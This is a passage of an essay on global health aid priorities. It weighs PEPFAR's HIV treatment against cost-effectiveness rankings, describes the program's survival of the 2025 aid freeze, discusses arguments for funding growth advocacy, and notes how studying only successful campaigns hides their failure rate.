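Evidence about what the two approaches achieved changed the comparison more. A trial described in *Comparative effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of antiretroviral therapy and pre-exposure prophylaxis for HIV* found that early treatment cut transmission between partners by 96%. If one untreated person in 20 would infect somebody else each year, and each prevented infection saves 22 years of life, preventing almost all of those infections would roughly double the benefit of treatment.

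Some of the recommended prevention worked less well than economists had hoped. Oster estimated that treating other sexually transmitted infections would prevent HIV at $3.67 per year of life saved. Her figure rested on a trial in Mwanza, Tanzania, where such treatment cut new HIV infections by 40%. A later review of nine trials found that it had worked only in Mwanza. Over suggested that the trials might have missed real benefits because researchers had to give the comparison groups advice on prevention too. That is possible, but it still leaves the $3.67 estimate uncertain. Other items on the 2002 list held up better, and PEPFAR itself paid for drugs that stop mothers from infecting their babies.

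### A defence of the economists

In the Center for Global Development's *Did Economists Really Get Africa’s AIDS Epidemic “Analytically Wrong”?*, some of Sandefur's colleagues reply that vaccines and malaria prevention were also feasible in 2003, and that nobody can be sure that only AIDS treatment could have brought in new money. Prices might have fallen for those programmes too. Buyers have since negotiated a 43% cut in the price of pneumococcal vaccine and a 90% cut for hepatitis C treatment. The colleagues conclude that if PEPFAR was the best choice, the people who made it "got lucky".

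The outcome was partly lucky, because the trial on transmission came years later. The fall in prices was less a matter of luck, because the letter to the Lancet had predicted it. The defenders' strongest argument is that economists should model such changes instead of abandoning cost-effectiveness analysis.

Much of the dispute can be resolved by considering who was receiving the advice. The Global Fund had $1.96 billion to divide, so ranking programmes by DALYs per dollar was a sensible way to start. A campaigner seeking new money from Congress also had to consider what Congress would approve. Suppose a malaria plan would have saved three times as many lives as PEPFAR but had a 10% chance of passing, while PEPFAR had a 50% chance. The campaigner should have backed PEPFAR, because it would have saved more lives in expectation (0.5 × 1 versus 0.1 × 3). An economist could therefore truthfully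 say that the malaria plan was better and still support PEPFAR.

### What kept PEPFAR alive in 2025 and 2026

When President Trump froze American aid in January 2025, officials again had to choose between treatment and prevention. Within days the State Department exempted life-saving HIV work, but most prevention, including testing, was cut back, Reuters reporter Julie Steenhuysen wrote. Congress then rejected the administration's proposed cut to PEPFAR and approved close to $6 billion for global HIV work in 2026, about the same as the year before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program*.

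In the Center for Global Development's *Impact Data Helped Saved PEPFAR. What About Everything Else?* (2026), Charles Kenny gives data some of the credit for saving PEPFAR, arguing that the year's events showed how useful good outcome figures are for justifying aid. PEPFAR's supporters used such figures. In *Statement from David Kramer, Executive Director of the Bush Institute, regarding PEPFAR*, Kramer told senators that the programme had saved 26 million lives and allowed nearly 8 million babies to be born without HIV.

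These figures described past results. The US government took PEPFAR's data platform offline in early 2025 and later restored it without that year's results. It published the first batch of them on 17 April 2026, according to KFF's *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (2026), after Congress had settled the 2026 budget. Good data also did not protect all HIV work from the first round of cuts. According to the Center for Global Development, the cancelled awards were due to cover treatment for 2.3 million people, more than half in South Africa.

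Other people give different explanations. In Devex's *What we talk about when we talk about foreign aid*, two campaigners who counted the American jobs lost to the cuts say state-by-state figures got people to call their senators. The newsletter post *Can the Last Person in U.S. Global Health Please Turn Off the Lights?* (2026) credits Becky Bunnell, a senior official who kept money moving inside PEPFAR. All of these may have helped, and we can't test how the vote would have gone if one of them had been missing.

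The treatment programme was the main part to survive. It still reached 20.6 million people in late 2025, but the Center for Global Development's *PEPFAR's Stable Numbers are Hiding Lost Progress* points out that the number had been growing the year before. In a survey of 1,700 sites, three-quarters of the American-funded organisations had ended services for the people at highest risk of HIV, according to AVAC's *Innovation Without Access is Injustice* (2026). Over had warned in 2010 that patients already on treatment would have a claim to continued support, leaving less money for prevention. Protecting these patients in an emergency is easy to defend, since they may die without their drugs, but it reverses the 2002 advice, and the people infected as a result will need decades of treatment.

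PEPFAR's future is also less secure than its budget suggests. In July, *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty as financial cliff* (Kent, 2026) reported that 120 HIV awards would expire in September with no concrete replacement.

### The argument for growth

Hillebrandt and Halstead (2020), in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, make a larger claim against effective altruists' priorities. "Randomista development" is their name for programmes that researchers can test in randomised trials, like those GiveWell recommends. They argue that research and advocacy for growth-friendly policies can often be ["orders of magnitude more cost-effective"]. Their argument goes roughly like this:

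1. Richer countries have less poverty, longer lives and more satisfied people, and differences in income explain much of the gap.
2. Programmes that researchers can test in trials do little to raise a whole country's income.
3. Research and advocacy can improve the policies that determine growth.
4. Growth is worth so much that even a small chance of speeding it up beats direct aid.

They draw heavily on Lant Pritchett, who wants aid to focus on national development. Pritchett (2019) argues that a lack of knowledge from trials doesn't hold countries back, or even stop them from running good programmes. He also doubts that we can learn much about one place from a result in another. In *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, he recalls that donors were already turning from national development to specific programmes when only a handful of trials existed. If so, trials didn't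 cause the shift, though they later helped to justify it.

An invented example shows why the fourth step is attractive. A country has 50 million people with an average income of $1,000, and a reform raises growth by one percentage point a year for ten years. Incomes end up about 10% higher, which is worth $5 billion a year, or $50 billion if the gain lasts another decade. A $5 million grant would do as much good as cash transfers if it raised the chance of reform by one in 10,000. To match the Ituri nets, at 16 times cash, it would have to raise the chance by one in 625. (Both thresholds would be higher if most of the gains went to people who were already better off.)

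### Can donors cause growth?

Few people dispute that growth matters. The third step is the weak one, because a donor needs to know which policies cause growth and how to get a government to adopt them.

Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared a Nobel prize for their experiments on poverty, doubt that economists know how to raise economic growth. They point out that child deaths have fallen sharply even in some countries with slow growth, thanks to vaccination, malaria prevention and better care for newborns. Experts know how to make progress on these health problems and can measure whether they have succeeded.

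The record of advice on growth supports their doubts. In the 1980s and 1990s, lenders urged many poor countries to privatise, open up to trade and control their budgets, often with disappointing results. Pritchett answers that if doctors turn out to be wrong about which diet protects the heart, we should doubt the diet but still want a healthy heart. That is a fair defence of growth as a goal, but a donor still has to choose a particular way to promote it.

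Governments may also refuse the advice. In 2019, voters in Chile protested against the market policies under which their country had become one of the richest in South America. South Korea, Taiwan and China adopted their growth policies under authoritarian governments, so their success is weak evidence of whether a foreign donor could persuade a democracy to do the same. It is also weak evidence of what donors can achieve in general, since national leaders made the decisive choices.

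Health aid may contribute to growth, which complicates the second step. Hillebrandt and Halstead say that improving health is not the best way to raise growth, but Sandefur cites research attributing about a third of the revival in Africa's growth in the 2000s to antiretroviral drugs. KFF's *Assessing PEPFAR's Economic and Educational Spillover Effects* also links PEPFAR to faster growth in income per person. Its companion study, *Assessing PEPFAR's Health Spillover Effects Beyond HIV* (Kates, Crown and colleagues, 2026), links PEPFAR to fewer deaths from all causes and better maternal and child health. These are correlations, and PEPFAR did not choose its countries at random. Still, they make it harder to sort aid into programmes that relieve poverty and reforms that end it.

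It is too early to settle the question using recent grants. Coefficient Giving's fund for growth in poorer countries is new, and even a successful reform takes years to affect national income, by which time exports, wars and elections will have affected it too. Observers could not distinguish a think tank that raised the chance of reform by one in 625 from one that raised it by one in 60,000, although the first would do as much good per dollar as bed nets and the second would do less than cash transfers.

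### The attempts that failed

PEPFAR and the fast-growing Asian economies show that very large gains can happen, and that budgets and prices that look fixed may change. Donors can't use these cases to estimate how often similar attempts fail, because writers choose such cases after learning how they ended.

Whether activism saves lives more cheaply than bed nets depends heavily on how often campaigns fail. PEPFAR has saved roughly a million lives a year. If activists had brought it forward by one year by spending $100 million, they would have saved a million lives at $100 each, about 40 times as cheaply as nets. If 39 other campaigns of the same size achieved nothing, the 40 together would have cost $4,000 per life, about the same as nets. With 400 such failures, donors would have saved more lives by buying nets. Nobody knows which of these failure rates is closest to the real one.

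Even careful case studies tend to start from successes. In 2022 the Center for Global Development commissioned an outside assessment of its own influence, led by the historian Benjamin Soskis. It covers five "notable" initiatives from the think tank's first 20 years. For the case study on HIV financing, the researcher interviewed 21 people, including ten current or former researchers at the think tank. The interviewees agreed that it had played a sizable role. Their accounts help explain how ideas reached officials, but they are weak evidence of how often that happens.

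Open Philanthropy tried to learn from a wider range of cases in its history-of-philanthropy project. For that project, Luke Muehlhauser published *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* in 2017, on how advocates and funders built new fields. He included the conservative legal movement, which became powerful, but also cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, which met resistance from established scientists. Including disappointments is better than studying only successes, but he didn't draw the cases at random from a complete list, so readers can't use them to estimate a failure rate.

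A historian could get closer by listing every health programme that an American president has asked Congress to fund since 1960, and recording which ones passed, how long they lasted and what they achieved. That list would still leave out the campaigns that never reached a president.
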